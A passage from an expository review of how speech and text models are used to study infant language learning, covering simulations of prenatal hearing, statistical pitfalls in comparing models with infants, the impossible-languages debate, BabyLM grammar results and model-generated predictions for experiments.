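Cruz Blandón and colleagues simulated both groups. To imitate hearing in the womb, they built a filter from measurements in sheep, in which researchers had recorded the response of a fetus's inner ear to sound outside the mother. It weakens sound below 500 hertz by roughly 10 to 35 decibels and higher frequencies by 35 to 45. They then estimated how much speech each group hears, counting from 27 weeks of pregnancy, when hearing begins to work:

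| Hours of speech | Full-term | Preterm | No hearing before birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the womb, filtered (2.6 hours a day) | 223.9 | 43.7 | 0 |
| In intensive care (0.5 hours a day) | 0 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Afterwards, up to 12 months (2.9 hours a day) | 1,044 | 935.2 | 1,044 |

All the speech came from English audiobooks. The researchers trained the same two kinds of model as in 2023, three times for each condition, each time with a different random starting point and order of recordings. The models received each recording only once.

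They then tested the models at simulated ages from birth to 12 months. Two tests used synthetic speech to repeat the 2021 experiments on tones and sound patterns. The other two came from MetaEval. One used 120 utterances spoken to babies and 120 spoken to adults, all from the ManyBabies recordings, and the other used vowels in words such as "head" and "hid", spoken by 139 people.

Hearing speech before birth changed how the models developed. The preferences of the model that predicts sound rose at first without prenatal speech but fell with it. The length of the prenatal period also affected results in some tests. The full-term and preterm versions of the contrastive model differed a lot at birth in how well they separated the tones, then became more alike from 7.5 months. Matching the two versions by age since conception, or by total hours of speech, did not remove the differences.

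These changes did not make the models more like infants overall. The two MetaEval tests, each run at four ages, gave eight comparisons. With or without prenatal speech, the contrastive model was compatible with infants in all eight. The sound-predicting model was compatible in the four on vowels but in none of the four on the preference for speech to babies. On tones and sound patterns, prenatal speech did not change the full-term contrastive model's score and lowered the sound-predicting model's by one match.

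The score counts the ages at which a model passes, so it can't show whether the model's ability changes in the same direction as infants'. For example, infants' preference for speech addressed to babies grows with age. The contrastive model's preference also grew if it was given prenatal speech, but shrank if it wasn't. Both versions got full marks because both stayed above the lower limit at every age.

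The scores for tones and sound patterns are also less reliable than they look. The researchers counted a model as having an ability if the average of its three runs was more than one standard error from zero. With only three runs, a model with no real effect would pass this test by chance about 42 per cent of the time. The researchers also reversed their assumption about preference for the sound patterns, because infants prefer common patterns to surprising ones in that case, so a single rule didn't predict both preferences.

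The preterm models matched their infants best, in seven of eight comparisons for the sound-predicting model and five of eight for the contrastive one. Both kinds of model could separate the Cantonese tones at every age, and preterm infants keep that ability longer than full-term infants do. A model that never loses the ability will automatically match preterm infants at more ages, so the better match is probably not evidence that the simulation of early birth worked.

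The simulation shows that starting with muffled speech can affect what a model learns later, but the effect may not depend on what the womb lets through, since 224 hours of speech altered in another way might have changed the models just as much. Training a model on speech with the low frequencies removed would be a useful control. The filter also leaves out background noise in the womb and the mother's voice travelling through her own body.

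Training the models on each recording only once may also have limited their performance. Their error rate on a standard ABX test of English sounds was 9 to 13 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for similar models trained repeatedly on the same recordings.

### What an hour of training stands for

Cruz Blandón and colleagues placed the models on an age scale using recordings from five cultures, in which infants heard an average of 14.6 minutes of speech an hour, or 2.9 hours over a 12-hour waking day. Estimates of how much speech children hear differ enormously, so the resulting ages are very uncertain.

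They suggest comparing only the shapes of the curves when the hours are this uncertain. This seems a better test than counting matches at exact ages, but it requires knowing the shape of the infant curve, and for most abilities we don't.

A ten-month-old has heard more speech than a five-month-old, but also has a better memory, a longer attention span and more control over head movements. In these models, only the amount of speech changes. Even if estimates of how many hours of speech infants hear were perfect, a mismatch between model and infant results might come from the growth of memory or attention rather than from how the model learns language.

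### Whether the effect sizes mean the same thing

Suppose a model's average prediction error is 2.06 on the 120 utterances to babies and 2.00 on the 120 to adults, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for each. Its effect size is

d = (2.06 − 2.00) ÷ 0.15 = 0.40

This effect size is almost the same as the infants' 0.39 in the earlier example. But the infants' scores vary because infants differ from one another and get distracted, whereas the model's scores vary because some utterances are harder to predict than others. If the researchers first averaged the errors over groups of ten utterances, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.15 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.047, and the effect size would rise to about 1.3 without any change to the model.

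Averaging over several training runs doesn't solve this, because runs that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the recordings are much more alike than children who grow up in different families. Cruz Blandón and colleagues recommend using a model's effect size to follow the relative strength of an ability over time, and advise against treating it as the effect size an infant would show. This is sensible, but the compatibility rule still compares the model's effect size directly with the infants' lower limit.

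A closer comparison would need many copies of a model, each trained on speech from a different family. Researchers could feed the copies' responses into a simulation of the test itself, like the model of an infant in a head-turn booth that Bergmann, ten Bosch and colleagues built in 2013. Differences between copies would then have similar causes to differences between infants. Räsänen notes that few researchers have yet tried to model differences between individual children.

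Another solution is to compare answers to individual questions, which avoids effect sizes. Räsänen describes DevBench, a set of tests of words, grammar and meaning that Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It tests a model on the same items that children answered, then compares the two distributions of responses. Suppose 70 per cent of children choose the right picture for a word and 20 per cent choose the same wrong picture. A model that gives those two pictures probabilities of 70 and 20 per cent matches the children better than a model that is always right. Comparing children of different ages with models at different stages of training gives a developmental trajectory.

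DevBench only works for models that can process pictures as well as language, and most of its data come from children past infancy. Extending it to infants would be difficult because each baby can respond to very few items. Researchers would have to pool many infants' responses to the same recordings, as the ManyBabies laboratories have begun to do.

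## What a match or a mismatch between model and human allows one to conclude

Even if a model matched infants on every test at every age, researchers could not infer from the match how infants learn. But they can draw some conclusions from a match, and others from a mismatch if they can find its cause.

### What a success shows

If a model acquires an ability from some input, a learner that starts out like the model can acquire it from the same input. The clustering model that reproduced the difference between American and Japanese infants on "r" and "l" learned only from recordings, so recordings are enough to produce it. The correspondence autoencoder also needed pairs of matching words, so its success shows only what an infant who had such pairs could learn.

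A model's success can also show that a mechanism isn't necessary for a behaviour. The clustering model had nothing like consonant categories, so the infants' behaviour doesn't require them. The same argument applies to rhythm, since models still matched newborns on scrambled speech, and to transitional probabilities, which DP-Parse never computes. The model doesn't have to resemble an infant, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a mechanism is necessary. But this holds only for the behaviour tested, and infants may need consonant categories for something else.

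A success can't show by itself that people use the model's mechanism. Suppose infants who learn by mechanism A would show a certain result in 90 per cent of experiments, and infants who learn by mechanism B in 80 per cent. Finding the result multiplies the odds in favour of A by only

0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1

If mechanism A would produce a result in 90 per cent of experiments and mechanism B in only 10 per cent, observing the result multiplies the odds of A over B by nine. A match is therefore strong evidence for a mechanism only if the alternatives would probably not have produced the same result. Models that learn sounds, then words, then meanings resemble infants, but almost any training would produce that order, so the resemblance is weak evidence about how infants learn.

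*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) discusses a thought experiment in which aliens come to Earth and learn to produce language by reading everything ever written. The linguist Philip Resnik asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, but a dolphin scientist who could examine a shark's brain would still learn a lot. This seems right, though the dolphin would mostly learn what hunting requires, and much less about how dolphins hunt.

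### What a failure might mean

A mismatch may come from the learner, the input, the test or the assumption that links the model's score to people's behaviour. To find out which, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

The basic autoencoder distinguished "r" from "l" equally well whether it was trained on English or Japanese. The clustering model, trained on the same recordings and given the same test, did show a difference between the two training languages, so the autoencoder's failure was due to the learner. With STELA the input made the difference, because the same kind of model showed a native-language advantage after training on audiobooks but not after training on home recordings. The partial success of the added biases suggests that a better learner might still cope with the home recordings.

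A model that fails a test might still have learned just what infants learn, because the result can depend on the measure or the linking assumption. In the study of Mandarin tones, a similarity measure showed no correction for the previous tone in the model trained without transcripts, but classifiers detected some in the same model's representations. In the simulation of hearing before birth, Cruz Blandón and colleagues assumed that infants listen longer to speech they find hard to predict, but had to assume the opposite for common sound patterns.

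The human result may also be wrong. *ManyBabies 3* found no sign that infants learn from ABA and ABB examples, so text models that learned nothing from such examples no longer seem to differ from infants in this respect.

A control can sometimes narrow down the cause of a failure. The poor recordings can't fully explain why all five models failed on the Catalan vowels, because speech recognisers trained with transcripts succeeded.

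### Three requirements for simulating an infant

Dupoux argued that a model of language learning should work at full scale, receive realistic input and be given the same tests as people.

Large-scale models are useful because verbal theories and toy models often lead to the wrong answer when several tendencies work against each other. In 1997, Kuhl and colleagues observed that parents talking to infants pronounce certain vowels further apart than usual, which ought to make the vowels easier to learn. But when Ludusan and colleagues ran a word-finding program on recordings in 2015, it did no better on speech to children than on speech to adults, and perhaps slightly worse. Parents also pronounce each vowel less consistently when talking to children, and this more than cancels the benefit. Large-scale models can also show that a task is easier than it looks. For example, programs can learn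 a fair approximation of what words mean from language alone, using which words occur together, even though this would seem impossible.

Dupoux wants realistic input because even a small simplification can change the task, and not always by making it easier. A transcript makes words much easier to find, but it removes the melody of speech, which could help with learning grammar. Researchers who separate speech from household noise in advance do part of the infant's work. But a failure on fully realistic input is hard to diagnose, as the home recordings showed, so researchers need simplified input as well.

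Dupoux proposes a standard called cognitive indistinguishability. A human and a machine meet it on a given set of tests if their results overlap numerically. Each test should measure what it is supposed to (validity), give scores that chance affects little (reliability), and be usable with adults, children and computers. The standard concerns what a learner knows at each age, so a model could meet it even if it works nothing like a child.

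Overlap is easy when the human result is imprecise. The pooled effect size for telling foreign vowels apart has a confidence interval from 0.20 to 1.10, so models with effect sizes of 0.3 and 1.0 would both count as matches, although one effect is more than three times as large as the other.

A harder test comes from Dupoux's observation that some children hear more than ten times as much speech as others but start to babble at much the same age, between 6 and 10 months. If babbling depended only on the amount of speech heard, and the children who hear most began at 6 months, those who hear a tenth as much would begin at 5 years. Dupoux reports similarly narrow ranges for first words and first combinations of words. In most of the simulations described so far, age is represented only by hours of speech, so a model given a tenth as much speech per year would reach any given score at ten times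 the age. Children evidently don't develop this way, perhaps because they need only a certain minimum of speech, or because maturation determines the timing.

### Performance and competence

People often know more than they show. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers allow for this with infants and animals but seldom with machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Infants, for example, drop their toys as though they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that is supported. They know about falling but lack the motor control to show it.

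Allowing for such obstacles can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to speak, but its vocal tract may be the only reason. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn language than their failure to speak.

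Firestone recommends comparing machines with people by giving the machine human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each. Image-recognition networks, for example, can misclassify a picture after changes that people can't see. But human eyes blur fine detail. When researchers looked for changes that would fool networks fitted with a simulated retina, the altered pictures also fooled people who saw them only briefly. Networks have also labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". They had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

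The same reasoning applies to the speech recognisers that outperformed American listeners. The listeners had to judge very short extracts by ear, whereas the recognisers' scores were computed directly from their internal representations. Blurring the recognisers' input as the ear does would show how much of the gap comes from the limits of human hearing alone.

Instructions and practice can affect a comparison between models and people as much as hearing can. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute about sentences with nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a distant noun. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled these sentences better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences.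 When he put a few examples in the prompt, large models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been given. The examples may have taught the models something new instead of revealing what they already knew, but the same is true of the people's training, so the comparison is fairer with the examples.

A model's score also depends on how researchers get the answer. They can ask the model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better, or they can compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Asking adds a task that has little to do with knowing grammar. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that more demanding methods like this lower scores, especially for small models with little training data, which include most models of infants. The same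 problem may partly explain why a larger model, o3-mini, scored poorly on Ma and Xu's artificial grammar, since it often looked only for exact matches among the examples.

These considerations don't explain every failure. Firestone describes nine image networks, all of an older type, that learned to tell whether two shapes touched but performed near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find this task trivial. Differences in eyesight can't explain the networks' failure, and they chose between the same two answers as people did. The failure looks like a real gap in what those networks could learn.

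Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying that a model has an ability just because it works differently from a person. They are right if the question is what an AI system can do, since a program that adds by an unfamiliar method can still add. But the method matters to a psychologist who wants to know how infants find words.

### Choices that can produce a match

A network like wav2vec 2.0 has 12 layers, each with its own representation of the same sound, and researchers have no theory of infants that determines which to use. They also choose how to measure the distance between representations, and this choice can reverse the result of an ABX trial. If A = (3, 0), B = (1, 1) and X = (1, 0), the trial fails by straight-line distance, because X is 2 from A and 1 from B, but succeeds by angle, because X points in the same direction as A and 45 degrees away from B.

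Twelve layers and two distance measures give 24 possible results. If the model had no real effect, and the 24 results were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower. But a researcher who tries everything and reports the best layer can easily find a match with people by chance.

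Researchers can avoid this problem by making these choices before they compare the model with people, preferably on the basis of some other test. Koga and colleagues chose HuBERT's ninth layer because it represents phonemes well, a reason unrelated to critical periods. Reporting results for the other layers too would have shown whether their finding depended on this choice.

Researchers also decide how many times a model goes through its training data. Cruz Blandón and colleagues allowed one pass, since a child hears each utterance once, and their models made more errors on English sounds than similar models that went through the same recordings repeatedly. Readers can therefore conclude little from a claim that a model learned from as much speech as a child hears unless they know the number of passes.

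### Languages that no one could speak

The best-known dispute about what we can learn about people from models concerns text models and invented languages. Noam Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn and lets them learn quickly. In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that language models learn humanly impossible languages just as easily as real ones. They cited a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on unnatural versions of a language, for example with part of each sentence reversed.

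Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, argue that language models share some human learning biases. Their main evidence is an experiment they helped run, described in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, from randomly shuffled sentences to versions with rules that require counting words. The models learned none of the altered versions as well as English. Kallini and colleagues suspect the reason is information locality, the tendency of words that depend on each other to be close together. GPT-2 benefits from this because it predicts one word at a time, and people may benefit because they process speech as it arrives.

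In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) read the same experiment differently. They say that only two kinds of altered language were much harder than English. One was shuffled at random, so it had no order to learn. The other used a different fixed scramble for each sentence length, so a model in effect had to learn many languages. GPT-2 learned several of the others almost as easily as English, including one that Mitchell and Bowers had designed. They find the same pattern in the other studies that Futrell and Mahowald cite, including one by Imry Ziv and colleagues in which models had no trouble with partly reversed languages. Bowers and Mitchell add that finding a language that models can't learn proves nothing, because every learning method must do badly on some kinds of data, but that a single impossible language that models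 learn easily is enough to count against them.

In their 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald say that every altered version was harder than English. This is compatible with "almost as easily", so the two sides disagree less about the results than about how large a difference has to be to matter. Futrell and Mahowald don't think a model has to fail on impossible languages to be informative, and they point out that people may not fail either. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people real Italian rules and impossible ones, and the participants learned both about equally fast and equally well. This counts against the claim that humans can't learn such rules, but the participants already had a native language and could have solved the impossible rules as puzzles. An infant might not be able to learn the impossible rules at all. The study is better known for finding that a brain area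 important for language responded differently to the two kinds of rule.

Bowers and Mitchell are right that scrambling words differently for each sentence length is a poor test, because the result is more complex than English as well as less natural. But their general argument is too strong. Although every learning method must fail on something, it need not fail on the languages people don't speak. If models had more trouble with unnatural languages than with equally complex natural ones, that would be a real similarity to people.

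*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have more trouble learning languages that break common word-order patterns. For example, languages that put the verb before the object, like English, nearly always put "in" before "the house", while languages that put the verb last, like Japanese, nearly always put it after. The researchers made versions of English and Japanese that each broke one of five such patterns. Models often learned these versions more slowly, though by some measures they eventually did about equally well. Since the models have no biases specific to language, the researchers tentatively conclude that people's preference for the usual orders could also come from general learning biases.

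But the program that made the changes made mistakes. In English, only 59 per cent of its swaps of "is" with the words after it were correct, compared with 96 per cent for swaps of auxiliaries with verbs. Text with mistakes is harder to learn whatever its word order. The researchers admit that this could explain some or all of the difference, as Bowers and Mitchell point out.

Futrell and Mahowald claim only that models and people share some biases, which seems reasonable. *Language Re-generation* (2026) also describes the overlap as partial. Bowers and Mitchell's stronger point may be that language models need many orders of magnitude more language than a child does. A bias that helps a model learn English slightly faster than scrambled English doesn't come close to explaining how children learn from so little.

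All of this concerns written words. De Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema object in *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models*, a commentary on the same article, that text leaves out many of the interesting questions about language. For speech models, speech played backwards already serves as something close to an impossible language. The models in the scrambling experiments could tell languages apart in backward speech, but infants could not. Their biases therefore differ, unless differences between the tests explain the result.

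### A review of models that learn grammar

Chomsky's case for a universal grammar rests partly on the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language without built-in constraints. If a model without such constraints learned grammar from what a child hears, the argument would fail. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) reviews nine studies that bear on this. Four came from the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words.

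The usual test contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Words of training text | Share that is transcribed speech (per cent) | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 19 | 86 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 19 | 81 |
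| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 56 | 80 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 58 | 75 |
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 0 | 73 |

Individual adults agree with the expected answer about 90 per cent of the time. Children may reach an adult level by age five, after roughly 50 million words, so none of these models does as well on a comparable amount of text. The models do much worse on rarer constructions, which matter more to Chomsky's argument. GPT-2 scored 65 per cent on a test of such constructions after training on 10 million words, and it was hardly better than chance at forming questions.

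Bazin and colleagues find several problems with treating these models as children:

- There is no agreement on what realistic training text is. The share of transcribed speech runs from none to all of it, and the winner of the 10-million-word track in 2025 used no speech to children.
- The models go through their text 3 to 10 times. Ten passes over 100 million words is a billion words of practice. The organisers originally justified unlimited passes by saying that people can return to their memories of language, but gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way.
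- Some of the models, such as ELC-BERT and MiniBERTa, learn only to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so they can't produce sentences in the ordinary way. GPT-BERT, the best model, also learns to predict the next word.
- People can judge a sentence by itself, while the models only have to choose the better of two. Each person in the human comparison also judged only 335 pairs.

The reviewers conclude that models have neither refuted nor supported the poverty of the stimulus argument, which seems right. A success would have shown that grammar is learnable from such input without built-in constraints, but the failures could be due to these particular learners. For example, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with a different training task, networks can learn the right rule for forming questions from the same data that had led earlier networks to the wrong one.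 They didn't use speech to children, however, so their result doesn't settle what can be learned from a child's input.

Bazin and colleagues count Futrell and Mahowald among those who say the argument has been refuted. But in the 2026 reply, at least, Futrell and Mahowald claim only that learners don't need rigid constraints specific to language. Large language models do show this, but they learn from far more text than any child gets.

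The review's other main finding is that training on speech to children makes no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. The reviewers infer that models and children learn in different ways, since a good model of a child should benefit from a child's input. This is weaker evidence of a difference than the low scores are. Speech to children may be no better than other language for learning grammar, as the reviewers allow, or the test may not cover what it helps with. Many of the comparisons also involve different kinds of model. The review leaves out research on sounds and words, so its criticisms don't necessarily apply to speech models, though repeated passes and unrealistic input are common there too.

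### Predictions for new experiments

When two models match all the known results, a new experiment can decide between them if they predict different outcomes. The clustering model and the word-based model make different predictions about whether Japanese infants can tell "f" from "s". An ordinary infant laboratory could test this, but no one seems to have done so yet.

Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, turned this into a procedure. They studied sentences about giving, which can take two forms in English, as in "gave a treat to Luna" and "gave Luna a treat". Some verbs allow only one form, so we don't say "I donated the library the book". Children who hear a new verb in one form sometimes use it in the other, and Misra and Kim wanted to know what encourages this.

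Researchers trained small text models on about 4 million words of speech to children and chose which model to use in advance, based on a grammar test and a test of real verbs. They then taught the model an invented verb, "pilked", in a single sentence, allowing only the representation of the new word to change. Finally, they measured the probability the model gave to other sentences that used "pilked" in the sentence form it had not encountered.

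Before trying anything new, Misra and Kim checked that the model reproduced three findings about children. One is that three-year-olds extend a verb from "pilked me the ball" to "pilked the ball to me" more readily than the other way round. They then ran 36,288 teaching sentences, far more than any laboratory could test on children. The sentences varied in length, in the use of pronouns and in whether the earlier conversation had mentioned the things involved.

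The simulations led to two predictions. The first is that children will extend a verb more readily if they first hear it in a sentence with a natural order, where short and familiar things come first, as in "Laura pilked her a box with blocks". If they hear "pilked a girl with green hair it", they may conclude that the speaker avoided the more natural "pilked it to a girl with green hair" because the verb doesn't allow it. The second is that the phrase right after the verb will matter more than the next one, since its effect in the model was more than three times as large.

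Misra and Kim designed experiments to test both predictions but have not run them with children. They found few earlier cases in which a neural network's behaviour led to a human experiment, and none in research on child language acquisition. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested predictions about verb agreement on adults in 2021. Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky ran experiments on people in 2024 that followed from earlier work on a model. In another case, a human study done at about the same time happened to agree with a model's predictions.

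If children behaved as predicted, that would not show that they learn as the model does, and Misra and Kim don't claim it would. Linguists already knew that speakers prefer the natural order, so they could have made the first prediction without a model. The larger effect of the phrase right after the verb is less obvious in advance, so finding it in children would be better evidence that models can help researchers decide what to test.
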